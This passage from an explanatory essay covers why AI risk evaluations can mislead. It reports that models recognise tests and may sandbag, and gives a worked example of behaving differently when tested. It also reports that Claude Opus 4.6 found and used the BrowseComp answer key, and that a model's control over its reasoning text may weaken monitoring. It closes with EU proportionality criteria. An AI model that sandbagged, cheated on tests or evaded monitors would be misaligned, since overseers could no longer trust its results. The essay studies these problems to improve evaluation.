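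This happened on a small scale with ChatGPT agent. The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of a long chain of searching and reasoning, and it scored below the older o3 on those questions. SecureBio recognized the change because its staff had already seen the agent work properly. An evaluator who started a day later might have reported that the model was weak. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound.

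Refusals cause a similar problem, so Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on versions of Claude without the usual safety training. Even these versions refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions about Mythos 5.1.

A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with, because more effort from the evaluators may not help. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity in their title as the difference between how often a model shows some behaviour in test-like conditions (P_T) and in conditions like ordinary use (P_D):

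ED = P_T − P_D

An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. If half the tasks look like tests and half look like ordinary use, a model that shows the behaviour in every test-like task and never otherwise would average 50%, the same as a model that shows it half the time in both. Claims that a behaviour stays below some limit are especially vulnerable to this problem. In one of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, under a limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in ordinary use.

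The evidence that models recognise tests is fairly good. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude's internal activity that found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour. None of this shows that a model has hidden an ability in biology, and a model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. However, the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation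 of its misalignment assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A little sandbagging would ruin the test in the Bayes example. If one in ten of the dangerous models that would otherwise score high deliberately scored low, the probability of danger after a low score would rise from 2.7% to 7.5%. At about one in six, dangerous models would score low as often as safe ones, so a low score would provide no reassurance.

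Successes are more robust, and Vishwarupe and colleagues count claims that a model can do something among those that survive. The exception is when the model cheats. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. A high score obtained this way is evidence of considerable skill at finding things on the internet, but not by the method the test was meant to measure.

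### What European rules ask for

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on these evaluations, which should have both internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions of the test) and external validity. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes the code as requiring evaluations to address specific risk scenarios, be scientifically rigorous and match the context in which people are expected to use the model.

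On paper, this is close to the representation standard, since a risk scenario is much the same as a threat model. But EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on what that means for model evaluations. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the office, wrote up the findings in a personal capacity. A regulator should require an evaluation only if it is suitable, necessary and balanced.

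To be suitable, an evaluation has to provide enough information about the risk, which Mougan and colleagues break down into four criteria:

- Realistic: it reflects real conditions, including incomplete information and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: it detects meaningful changes in a model's ability, so it is neither saturated nor impossibly hard.
- Specific: it measures abilities that matter to the risk in question.
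- Rigorous: it follows good measurement practice and gives valid, reliable results.

An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, intrusion on the provider's business, and the need for access to sensitive parts of the model. Balancing then means judging whether the information is worth that burden, given the estimated risk and the provider's size. A good benchmark of almost anything could satisfy the sensitivity and rigour criteria, so only the other two suitability criteria tie the score to a danger.

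Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, saturated or worrying. For AI that finds flaws in software, the first stage might be HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the code containing an artificially inserted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find real flaws, but success is only a weak sign of risk. Evaluators could then use BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, followed by the larger and more expensive CyberGym.

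Such judgements can also become outdated quickly. Mougan and colleagues rated CyberGym highly for sensitivity in February 2026, but Epoch AI now considers it essentially saturated. A regulator who had required it as the most demanding stage would have to replace it within the year, so the criteria are more useful for rechecking tests regularly than for approving them once.

Mougan and colleagues leave open how to measure the information an evaluation provides. The Bayes example suggests one approach, asking before a test whether any plausible result would change the decision. By that measure, another knowledge benchmark for a model that already has full safeguards would fail the balancing step, even if it were cheap. A laboratory trial costing millions might pass if its result could justify lifting restrictions on scientists or stop another developer from publishing a model's weights.
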